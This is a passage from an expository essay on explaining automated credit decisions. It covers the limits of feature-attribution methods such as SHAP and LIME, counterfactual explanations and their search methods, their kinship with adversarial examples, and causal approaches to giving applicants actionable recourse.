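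A letter that names a feature that could get someone the loan can still mislead her if it doesn't say how to change that feature. Cheon and colleagues trained another XGBoost model on Give Me Some Credit, this time keeping exact values for income and credit use, and looked at the 23,459 people it refused. One of them was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved that person at values below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%. Someone in that position who was told only to use less credit could have cut their use to 55% and still been refused, although 66% would have been enough.

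SHAP listed income in 48.1% of its explanations, and changing income alone could have got the person the loan in 20.6% of those. In 10.7% of cases, though, the only change that worked was a decrease in income. One applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 would have got the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP and LIME included even one feature that could get the person the loan if changed alone, would keep working past some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect. None of the explanations consisted entirely of such features.

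Some of these dips are probably quirks of the training data. The model ranked borrowers much better on the data it learned from (0.937) than on new data (0.830), which suggests that it had partly memorised chance patterns. A lender can prevent such dips by choosing a model in which more income never counts against an applicant, and it has good reasons to do so whatever it puts in its letters.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

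Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is not limited to badly behaved credit models. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often applied to neural networks. The theorem does not cover LIME.

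The theorem also requires that the feature can vary over an interval around the person's value and that some of the baseline lies outside that interval. The type of model must be flexible enough to take the shape in question inside the interval and to follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet this condition.

Someone who sees a feature's score may want to know whether raising the feature would raise or lower the model's output. By the theorem, no method of deciding this from the score can be reliably better than guessing. A method's chance of being right on the hardest model where the output rises, plus its chance on the hardest model where the output falls, is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, such as whether the feature matters or not.

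The proof relies on how a model behaves far from the person. If a model uses only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output at the person's value minus its average output over the baseline. A model's designer can set its behaviour near the person, then raise or lower its output elsewhere until the feature gets any chosen score. So there are always two models that behave in opposite ways near the person but give her feature the same score.

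Two hypothetical banks judge applicants only on savings. Both give 100 points for a balance of $25,000 and 120 points for $60,000. Compared with a baseline person who has $60,000, an applicant with $25,000 gets a savings score of −20 at both banks. At the first bank, points rise steadily between the two balances. At the second, they fall to 90 at $30,000 before rising, so saving another $5,000 would help her at the first bank but hurt her at the second.

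This is a worst-case result, which a real credit model may not resemble, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For one simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients (the slope of the output at the person's values) did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

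The theorem doesn't apply to linear models such as the salary-and-balance rule, because anyone who knows the applicant's scores, her figures and the averages can recover the weights by division. In the first example, −20,000 / (75,000 − 95,000) gives 1 for salary, and 10,000 / (25,000 − 23,000) gives 5 for the balance. The division fails only if her value equals the average. If the average balance were $25,000, her balance would score zero, although another $5,000 would still get her the loan. But a letter that lists "salary" gives her neither the scores nor the averages, so she can't recover the weights from it.

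For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and seeing how the output changes. They calculate that roughly 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a small change, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of catching a sensitive one, provided the model's output doesn't change too abruptly. A responsiveness score works the same way, but tries only changes the person could make.

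### Advice that cannot change smoothly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a better attribution method. But Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always be both recourse sensitive and robust. An explanation is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can get what she wants by moving a limited distance, the scores point in a direction that gets her there. It is robust if a tiny change in her features never makes the scores jump. Robustness seems desirable because two nearly identical applicants would expect similar advice.

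They showed that, under mild conditions, some models make it impossible to have both. What the person wants must depend only on the model's outputs, she must not already have it, and some stretch of feature values open to her must be longer than the distance she can move. The model they construct is continuous, so the impossibility doesn't come from sudden jumps in its output.

Suppose a bank approves requests for $5,000 or less, and also requests for $20,000 or more, which it secures against the borrower's house. Applicants are willing to change the amount by up to $10,000. Someone asking for $7,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so her score for loan size must be negative to point her the right way. Someone asking for $18,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so her score must be positive. If the score changes smoothly between these two amounts, it must be zero somewhere, and that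 can happen only between $10,000 and $15,000, where applicants can succeed by asking for either less or more. An applicant with a score of zero could therefore get a loan by changing the amount, but her score wouldn't indicate a direction.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the same argument with the curve f(x) = x², where a person at zero can increase f by moving in either direction. They therefore expect a conflict with most models more complicated than a weighted sum. There is no conflict if the set of approved feature values is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved points stays inside the set, as it does on the approved side of the salary-and-balance line. Their theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, which give recourse but can differ sharply between similar applicants.

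When the two aims conflict, they would give up robustness. This is right from the applicant's point of view, since she gains nothing from advice similar to her neighbour's if neither of them can use it. They also suggest giving people every direction that works. In the loan example, the bank can easily do this by telling each applicant that it approves requests for up to $5,000 and for $20,000 or more.

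### Dividing up a score

The scores can be correct even though it is a mistake to use them as advice on what to change. In the salary example, −20,000 and +10,000 correctly divide up the gap between the applicant and the average, which is what Lundberg and Lee set out to do. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. A lender's staff can use the scores to spot a model that relies on something it shouldn't, and an applicant can use a list of reasons to check the right part of her file.

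But even "what contributed most" has more than one reasonable meaning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model's behaviour. The sufficiency test checks whether the listed features alone are enough to keep the prediction the same. The comprehensiveness test removes the listed features and checks how far the model's support for its prediction falls. Consider an applicant with both a low income and a recent default, under the rule that refuses anyone with either. A list containing only the default gets the best possible result on sufficiency but zero on comprehensiveness, because her low income would still cause a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to determine which test to use. If she wants to reapply, comprehensiveness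 is closer to what she needs, though deleting a feature from a file isn't the same as changing it to a value she could reach.

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that SHAP and LIME lean towards features that are sufficient for a prediction, while counterfactuals pick out features that are necessary, in the sense that changing them would change the prediction. In their example, a model answers yes if 0.45*a* + 0.1*b* is at least 0.5. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the total is 0.55. SHAP and LIME give much more credit to *a* than to *b* because *a* has the larger weight, but lowering *b* to 0.49 reverses the answer, as does lowering *a* to 0.88.

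They tested this on 200 people from each of three datasets, using two programs that search for counterfactuals. They let the programs change only one of the top three features according to SHAP or LIME and counted how often this was enough to reverse the prediction. On the German credit data, the programs succeeded less than half the time for each of these features, and often less than 30% of the time. They almost always succeeded when they could change everything except the top three, but that gave them 17 features to work with instead of one. The rankings were still of some use, since changing features with higher scores was generally more likely to reverse the prediction.

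The exception was a set of loans from Lending Club, where changing LIME's top feature alone was almost always enough to find one counterfactual. That feature was usually the loan grade, which the company assigns from the borrower's credit score and other information, so the borrower could not change it directly. Counterfactual searches could also suggest impractical changes. On the German data, one of the programs most often changed the number of people the applicant had to support, which few people would change to get a loan, and the number of existing credits. LIME ranked these features 18th and 13th.

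Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. One attempt to combine them, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), replaces SHAP's usual comparison group with a set of counterfactuals for the applicant. On three public datasets, this gave more useful advice about what to change than existing attribution methods. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, SHAP scores agree with a much simpler measure, which is how often each feature changes across the counterfactuals.

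With the salary-and-balance rule, the baseline could be the applicant's own file with $30,000 in the bank, which just reaches the threshold. Her salary would then score 0 and her balance −25,000, so the list would correctly point to her savings. The scores would also add up to her full distance from the threshold. But the −25,000 is in the bank's scoring units, not dollars, and to learn that she needs another $5,000 she would have to divide it by a weight she doesn't know. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* acknowledges a related gap and adds the direction of change to the scores separately. She needs the $30,000 figure from the baseline, and if the bank gives her that, she has little use for the scores.

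## What does a counterfactual explanation say, and how is it found?

The applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank could have got her loan with a balance of $30,000, a salary of $100,000 or smaller increases in both. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving her the alternative closest to her real figures, and many later methods are variations on their way of searching for it.

Wachter and colleagues' definition does not require the new score to be better than the old one, and a lender can give a counterfactual without knowing what causes people to repay. They mention someone who trusts Capricorns. A lender that did the same could truthfully tell a refused applicant that it would have accepted her if she had been born in early January, under Capricorn.

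### The closest possible world

The idea of closeness comes from Lewis's theory of conditionals, which Freiesleben (2021) summarises in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. On this theory, "If S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the possible world most like ours in which S holds. To judge whether a window would have survived a slower baseball, we imagine a world as much like ours as possible, except that the ball is slower, and ask whether the window breaks. Lewis thought that the most similar worlds keep the laws of nature and match the actual facts for as long as possible. He admitted that the vagueness of "similar" was still the weak spot of his theory.

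Lewis starts from a change and asks what would follow, whereas Wachter and colleagues start from the outcome the person wanted and look for the smallest change that produces it. They treat a world as a row of feature values and calculate the similarity between worlds with a chosen formula. They note that philosophers have long debated such formulas without agreeing on one, and they say the right choice depends on the case, the person's capabilities and which variables can change.

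### Searching for the nearest accepted file

Developers usually train a model by holding the data fixed and adjusting the model's weights, its internal numbers, until its predictions fit. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the person's data until the prediction changes. They look for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real file, x′ is an altered version of it, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered file, y′ is the score she wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two files. The squared term penalises altered files that miss the wanted score, and the distance term penalises those unlike her real file. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the squared term. The search raises λ step by step until the model's score is close enough to y′.

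For the distance they suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |x′ − x| / MAD

where each feature has its own MAD, or median absolute deviation. To get the MAD of salaries, take the median salary in the data, work out how far each person's salary is from it, and take the median of those gaps. A difference of one MAD is therefore an ordinary difference between people.

Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for balances (both figures are invented), and count money in thousands of dollars. With λ at 0.001, the search returns a balance of $28,000. This gives the applicant a score of $215,000, which is $10,000 short of the threshold, because the penalty for missing the target is so small that the search favors a smaller change. With λ at 0.01 the answer is $29,800, and with λ at 0.1 it is $29,980. The answers approach $30,000 without reaching it, so whoever runs the search has to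 check that the final file gets the loan.

The $30,000 balance is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5 away from her real file, and the $100,000 salary is 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25 away. Changing both, for example to a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000, gives a distance of 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. The bank would therefore tell her about the $30,000 balance.

If the MADs were $40,000 for salaries and $3,000 for balances, the salary change would be 0.63 away and the balance change 1.67. The bank would then tell the same applicant, refused under the same rule, that she needed a salary of $100,000. Under this rule, the salary change is closer whenever the MAD of salaries is more than five times the MAD of balances. Which change is closest therefore depends on who else is in the data and on how distance is measured, and neither is part of the bank's rule.

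Dividing by the MAD makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much. This is a sensible default, but how much applicants differ is a poor guide to how hard it is for any one of them to change. Salaries may vary widely because people have different jobs, but that doesn't make a $25,000 raise easier to get.

Adding up absolute differences rather than squared ones tends to give answers that change only a few features. With the first pair of MADs and a sum of squares, the nearest file would have a salary of about $78,450 and a balance of about $29,310. Wachter and colleagues prefer answers with fewer changes because they are easier to communicate and understand.

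They describe their method as explaining decisions without opening the "black box". That is true for the applicant, who needs to know nothing about how the model works, but only partly true for whoever runs the search, because the search follows the slope of the model's score. Following the slope is simple for a lender with its own neural network but not for an outsider. The search can also get stuck at an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

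### Impossible grades and changes of race

Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades to show how much the distance matters. Its inputs are a student's race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam, the LSAT. A prediction of 0 is average, and they looked for the nearest file that would get that prediction.

They first measured distance as a plain sum of squared differences. The data records race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. So they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the nearer counterfactual. The table gives each student's GPA, exam score and race, first as recorded and then in the counterfactuals found using two distance measures.

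| Prediction | Real file | Plain squared distance | Distance weighted by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

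Under the plain distance, one student needed a GPA of −1.6 and another a GPA of 8.4. The formula treats a point of GPA and a point on the exam as equal changes, although exam scores vary far more, so it puts nearly all the change into GPA. Dividing by each feature's spread removed the impossible grades. With the MAD-weighted distance, the GPAs did not change.

The model had predicted above-average grades for two of the students, so their explanations show what would have lowered their predicted grades. One of them would have got an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39, which meets the definition of a counterfactual, though few students would want such an explanation.

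Both black students' counterfactuals changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But race may still have affected a prediction when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. The same network made the predictions for the white students, whose explanations never mention race. Wachter and colleagues make this point and say that large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias.

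### What later methods added

The law school experiment shows that a nearby file with the right score may still be useless, and researchers have since added requirements. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), presents a program called DiCE that includes many of them.

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the altered file the other outcome. A squared penalty that aims for a probability of 1 keeps moving the file further from the person's real one after it has crossed the threshold, so Mothilal and colleagues replaced it. Their penalty falls to zero once the model's probability of the wanted outcome reaches about 73%, which leaves a margin without requiring certainty.

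A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features. After the search, DiCE makes a counterfactual sparser by returning numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the new outcome holds.

A counterfactual is plausible if the altered file could belong to a real person. Karimi and colleagues distinguish plausibility from feasibility, which concerns what a particular person can do. They search for the nearest plausible file that gets the other outcome, a formulation that doesn't need λ. In their second experiment, on a diabetes-risk model, Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within the range of the training data. That would rule out a GPA of 8.4, but not a file that combines ordinary values in an absurd way.

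In one example from DiCE, a model predicts an income of $50,000 or less for a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education. In one counterfactual that DiCE generated, she has a master's degree and is 65, married and male. In another, she is still 22 but has a professional degree, is married and works 57 hours a week. Users can fix features such as age and sex or limit their ranges, and Mothilal and colleagues expect them to do so.

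Other methods build plausibility into the search. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) use a seven-part penalty to train a neural network that produces counterfactuals. The penalty covers validity, distance, the number of changes, and rules such as not gaining a degree without getting older. It also covers how crowded the data is around the new file relative to its neighbours, since a file in an empty region probably describes nobody.

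Diversity concerns a set of counterfactuals. If an applicant can't use one suggestion, a second that is almost the same won't help her. DiCE searches for several at once and rewards sets that are spread out. For two counterfactuals, the reward comes to

1 − 1 / (1 + distance between them)²

The reward is zero if the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. If the distance between them is the average of the MAD-weighted differences, with MADs of $20,000 and $10,000, the reward is 0.05 for balances of $30,000 and $30,500. It is 0.72 for the $30,000 balance and the $100,000 salary.

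On four datasets of bail, income and credit decisions, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten per person. Searches without the diversity reward returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew. A varied set also shows more of the decision boundary. Mothilal and colleagues gave a simple program the person's file and at most ten counterfactuals, and it assigned any new file the outcome of the most similar of these examples. It predicted the model's decisions near the person about as well as LIME, which uses 5,000 samples.

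But DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the person than those of methods designed only for closeness. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) also found that when DiCE's counterfactuals were more varied, they were often less close. Someone has to decide how many counterfactuals to show and which ones, and that choice matters most when the lender and the applicant have different interests.

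### The same mathematics as an attack

Researchers who study how to fool image classifiers use almost the same search. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph with a few pixels slightly altered, that resembles a real one but gets the wrong label. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that gives it a different label, and Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

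Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made the comparison exact. They proved that, for a model that is linear near the person, the 2017 method gives the same answer as DeepFool and another well-known attack under certain settings. For a score with weights w that falls short of the target by m, all three change the file by

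m × w / (sum of squared weights)

In the loan example, the weights are 1 for salary and 5 for the balance, and the shortfall is $25,000, so the formula gives 25,000 × (1, 5) / 26. The smallest change that closes the shortfall therefore adds about $962 to the salary and $4,808 to the balance. An attacker trying to deceive the bank and a bank explaining its refusal would both compute this same change.

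Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared how counterfactual methods and adversarial attacks ranked features by size of change, using data about income and bail. For methods of the same type, the rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. They ask whether lenders who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. Some of the similarity comes from their set-up, because they used straight-line distance, which spreads changes over many features, and let the methods change every feature. Wachter and colleagues had recommended the MAD-weighted distance partly to avoid such spread-out changes.

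Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what the features mean. A change in salary means something to the person who hears about it, unlike a change in the brightness of one pixel. Freiesleben objects that the kind of input can't be what separates them, because researchers have attacked models that use tables of meaningful features and have produced understandable counterfactuals for images.

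His own answer is that the model must be wrong about an adversarial example, whereas it may be right or wrong about a counterfactual. If a program read handwritten digits without ever making a mistake, we could still find the 9 that looks most like a given 3. That 9 would be a counterfactual for the 3, but no image could fool the program. He also thinks closeness matters more for counterfactuals, because an explanation with an unnecessary change, such as a change of sex, wrongly suggests that the change made a difference, while an attack that changes more than it needs to still works.

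Freiesleben illustrates the difference between explaining a decision and fooling the model with a bank whose model has learned that people with more pets repay more often. The bank gives an applicant an explanation if it tells her that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. If she gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does, she has fooled the model.

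Freiesleben is right that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, but the distinction is of limited use to a lender. To tell whether a counterfactual is also an adversarial example, the lender would have to know whether a person with the altered file would really repay, and the search doesn't reveal that. The two can coincide even in ordinary tables of data. The credit model that would have lent to one applicant only if she earned at least $581 less a month was probably wrong about her at the lower income, and a search for the nearest counterfactual could easily have returned that result. Freiesleben expects this to be more common with images, because the training data covers only a tiny part of the possible images and the nearest one with another label is probably of a kind missing from that data.

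### How the methods compare

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on four datasets with the same models and measurements, using at most 50 people with an unfavourable prediction for each combination. The table gives the results for five methods on a neural network that predicts credit default from 20 columns of data. CFVAE produces counterfactuals with a network trained on real records, and ROAR looks for counterfactuals meant to still work after the model changes.

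| Method | Success rate | Columns changed | Distance from the person | Distance to nearest real records | Seconds for the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 61 |

CFVAE's counterfactuals look most like real people but are the furthest from the person who asked. CoGS changes the fewest columns. The 2017 method stays closest to the person, but it failed for 30% of people. The averages leave those people out, and they may well have needed the largest changes. ROAR changed every column, apparently including sex and age group, which Ahmed and colleagues meant to keep fixed.

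They conclude that no method is best for every purpose, and they found that results on simple models don't carry over to more complex ones. The 2017 method succeeded for everyone on the linear credit model. A method called LARR succeeded completely on a linear bail model but failed completely on a neural network.

Ahmed and colleagues also worry about speed, since a website might have to answer at once. They write that the 2017 method consistently takes less than a second, but their measurements show this only for linear models. Even so, 38 seconds for 50 people is under a second each, and DiCE's 349 seconds is about seven seconds each, so a bank that sends refusals by letter could use either method.

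A separate test on the German credit data allowed up to five counterfactuals per person. It compared DiCE with the method from *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, which starts from real records of people with the wanted outcome. On the neural network, DiCE's sets were about four times as spread out as the other method's, and nearly five times as far from the person.

Ahmed and colleagues also checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results. They could compare numbers directly for 15 of the 27 methods, and 517 of the 725 numbers (71%) came within 15% of the original. All 32 of CFVAE's numbers came that close, but only 57 of 132 did for the method that starts from real records, though that method reliably produced valid counterfactuals. For the other 12 methods, they had no published figures to compare or had not yet run the comparison, and some of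 those methods came without usable code or data.

Ahmed and colleagues tried the 2017 method, one of the 12, on a small artificial problem and did not rerun the law school or diabetes experiments. Both the plain and the MAD-weighted distances gave valid counterfactuals. Weighting by the MAD reduced the change in the more heavily penalized feature from 0.238 to 0.003, the effect Wachter and colleagues had described.

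## Does a counterfactual tell the person what to do?

A counterfactual search returns a file that the model would accept, but it does not show how the applicant could come to have that file. Under the salary-and-balance rule, the bank would have lent to her if her salary had been $100,000. Whether she should look for a job that pays $100,000 depends on how the job would affect her savings, and searching the bank's model cannot show that.

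In their survey, Karimi and colleagues distinguish between an accepted file and an action that would lead to it. A bank that knows the action can work out the resulting file, but it can't work out the action from the file alone.

### Changes a person can make, and what they cost

Ustun and colleagues replaced the search for the nearest accepted file with a search for the cheapest action. They look for the set of changes *a* that minimises

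cost(a), where the model approves x + a and the person is able to make the changes in a

Whoever runs the search decides in advance which changes it can suggest. The settings can rule out any change to marital status, let a person gain a doctorate but not lose one, and allow only whole numbers of credit cards.

The method covers linear models such as the salary-and-balance rule. Standard optimisation software either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that none exists, which took less than a tenth of a second in the experiments. The proof is useful because an ordinary search that finds nothing, or finds only an impossible change such as being ten years younger, does not show that no feasible action would change the prediction.

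Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change by a person's percentile among everyone the model might judge. When the aim is to advise someone, the difficulty of raising a feature depends on how much the change shrinks the share of people above her. Halving that share always counts as equally hard, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts the same as moving from the 50th to the 75th. This reflects how much harder it is to move up near the top. But unless an expert adjusts the weights, the same percentile move also counts as equally hard in income and in savings.

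"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" uses a simple measure to check whole models. For each person a model refuses, it considers the changes that would reverse the decision and finds how far, in percentiles, the person must move at least one feature. One experiment compared versions of a model trained on records of 30,000 credit card holders. The versions made almost equally many mistakes, but the median required move rose from 20 percentiles to 39 as the model used fewer features. Another experiment trained a model on borrowers from the Give Me Some Credit dataset after removing everyone under 35. The median young adult it refused had to move some feature by at least 66 percentiles, against 14 for a model trained on everyone.

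The method can also list the easiest action for each combination of features, so that a person can choose. Some options that count as possible are still bad advice. One person in the German credit records had asked for $7,432 over 36 months, and one of the listed options was to ask for $912 over seven months and have a telephone. A loan of $912 is little use to someone who needs $7,000, and having a telephone doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. The list for a 28-year-old in the other dataset included going from no payments made 60 to 89 days late to one.

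Ustun and colleagues also warn that a person may follow the advice and still fail because she has unknowingly changed a feature that the list doesn't mention. They suggest telling her which other features must stay the same, or advising a slightly larger change to leave a margin. But changing one feature may change another, so she can't always keep the others the same.

### When one change brings others with it

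Karimi and colleagues, who devised the salary-and-balance rule, found two assumptions in the earlier work. The first is that a person who acts on each difference between her file and the counterfactual will end up with the counterfactual file. The second is that effort grows with distance, so the nearest file is the easiest to reach. Both assumptions are reasonable if no feature affects any other. If features do affect each other, the person has to keep the remaining features from changing, and the distance does not include that effort.

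To drop these assumptions, they use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature results from other features and from influences that nobody has recorded. In their example, people who want to buy a home save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + other savings

"Other savings" covers everything else that affects the balance, such as a gift from a relative. An action is then an intervention, written do(salary = $85,000) in Pearl's notation. It sets the applicant's salary to $85,000, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

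Working out what the action does to one particular person takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses her present file to find her unrecorded influences. Her balance is $25,000, of which 30% of her salary accounts for $22,500, so her other savings are $2,500. The action step sets her salary to $85,000. The prediction step runs the equations again with her own $2,500 in them, which gives

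balance = 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000

score = $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000

She gets the loan with a raise of $10,000. The raise in the counterfactual was $25,000 because it left her balance at its old value. If she earned $100,000, her balance would rise to $32,500 and her score to $262,500, which is $37,500 more than she needs.

Karimi and colleagues calculate that the $10,000 raise is about half as large a change as the other counterfactual, an extra $5,000 in the bank, when each change is divided by the range of that feature in their simulated data. Plenty of people would find it easier to save $5,000 than to get a $10,000 raise. The equation also leaves out time. If she saved 30% of her present salary every year, her balance would grow by $22,500 in a year and she would get the loan without a raise. The equation makes sense only as a description of the balance that people with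 a given salary tend to have.

Side effects can also work against her. Suppose the only job open to her at $100,000 is in another city, and moving there costs $6,000 of her savings. She takes the job and reapplies with $19,000 in savings. Her score is $100,000 + 5 × $19,000 = $195,000, so the bank refuses her, and she is further from the threshold than before. The counterfactual was true, since she would have got the loan with a salary of $100,000 and unchanged savings. But it put her exactly on the threshold, so she would have been refused even if the move had cost one dollar.

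### When acting on a counterfactual is certain to work

Suppose a person changes only the features that differ between her file and the counterfactual, and changes them to the counterfactual's values. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, she will end up with the counterfactual file if and only if the features she changes have no effect on the others. If they do have an effect, some other feature changes too, and her new file is not the one the bank said it would accept. The proof excludes rare cases in which a feature depends on another but does not respond to this particular change.

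If this condition fails, she may still get the loan, as she does if she earns $100,000 and saves 30% of it, but she is no longer guaranteed to get it. Saving another $5,000 meets the condition because her balance does not affect her salary. A cautious bank could therefore recommend only changes to features that affect no other features, but Karimi and colleagues object that this would restrict people unnecessarily, for example by never suggesting a side job.

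The bank can prevent the failure in the moving example without a causal model. It could tell the applicant that a salary of $100,000 will be enough if her balance is still at least $25,000. She knows much better than the bank what a move would cost her, so she could see that this job wouldn't meet the condition. But this statement wouldn't tell her that a $10,000 raise might be enough, so she could still seek a larger raise than she needs.

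Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on the German credit records, using equations they estimated from the data by linear regression. The model classed as a risk a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual differed from his file only in age, which amounts to advising him to wait six years. The intervention requiring the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which by their equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. They estimated that this would take 42% less effort. For 50 people whom the models classed as risks, acting directly on the counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the least demanding interventions when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

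The form of the action matters too. The do-operator cuts a feature off from its usual causes, which suits some actions, such as heating a greenhouse whatever the weather. But someone who borrows from her family still saves out of her salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow actions that add to a feature and leave its usual causes in place. If the applicant gets a $5,000 raise and a $2,500 gift, her balance rises by $1,500 from the raise and $2,500 from the gift, to $29,000. With her salary now at $80,000, that is just enough.

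Causal models also separate what can change from what a person can change directly. An applicant cannot directly raise her credit score, but it may rise if she pays off a debt. A search that treats the score as changeable may suggest raising it without showing her how, while one that treats it as fixed will underestimate the effect of paying off the debt.

### Advice without the true equations

Nobody knows the equations that govern a real applicant's salary and savings. Karimi and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their method, which they say applies to anyone who recommends actions in the real world. A method that ignores causes in effect assumes that the features are independent.

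Even experimental data can't always show how a change would affect a particular person. Suppose everyone in a town earns $60,000, and half of them have $20,000 in the bank while the other half have $30,000. A researcher picks people at random and gives them a job that pays $75,000. Afterward, half of the people with the new job have $20,000 and half have $30,000, the same split as before. Everyone's balance may have stayed the same, or the two groups may have swapped places because people with more savings spent $10,000 on moving and people with less received a $10,000 signing bonus. The experiment's results are identical either way. But consider an applicant with a $60,000 salary and $30,000 in the bank, whose score is $210,000. With the new job, the applicant's score would rise to $225,000 in the first case, enough to get the loan, but fall to $175,000 in the second, far too low.

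*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses an example of this kind to prove that no amount or type of data can guarantee recourse in general unless the true equations are known. The exception is again a change to features that affect nothing else. A bank could learn more by following the same people before and after a change of job, but only if the unrecorded influences on their savings stayed the same.

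They replaced the guarantee with a probability. The applicant gets the cheapest action for which

expected approval score − γ × standard deviation of that score ≥ 0.5

where the model approves anyone who scores at least 0.5, and γ (gamma) sets the size of the safety margin. They calculated the expected score in two ways. One way averages over many possible equations, assuming that the unrecorded influences are random amounts with a bell-shaped distribution, added to the rest. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates what the action does on average to people who match the applicant on every feature that the action can't affect.

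They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features modelled on the German records, so they knew the true equations and could check whether the advice worked. The table gives the share of people for whom the advice worked and the average size of the changes it recommended, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Basis for the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
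|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% / 15.8 | 100% / 11.0 | 100% / 15.2 |
| One set of straight-line equations estimated from data | 19% / 15.4 | 80% / 11.0 | 94% / 15.6 |
| One set of curved equations estimated from data | 41% / 15.6 | 87% / 11.1 | 92% / 15.1 |
| Average over possible equations | 100% / 18.0 | 100% / 11.7 | 100% / 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94% / 23.7 | 95% / 12.0 | 100% / 17.9 |

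The earlier paper used linear equations estimated from data on the German records. Here, the advice those equations produced failed four times out of five with logistic regression, probably because it recommends the smallest change expected to reach the threshold, so a small error in the equations can leave someone short. The safety margin fixes this but requires people to change more. With logistic regression, averaging over equations required 14% more change than advice based on the true equations, and averaging over similar people required 50% more.

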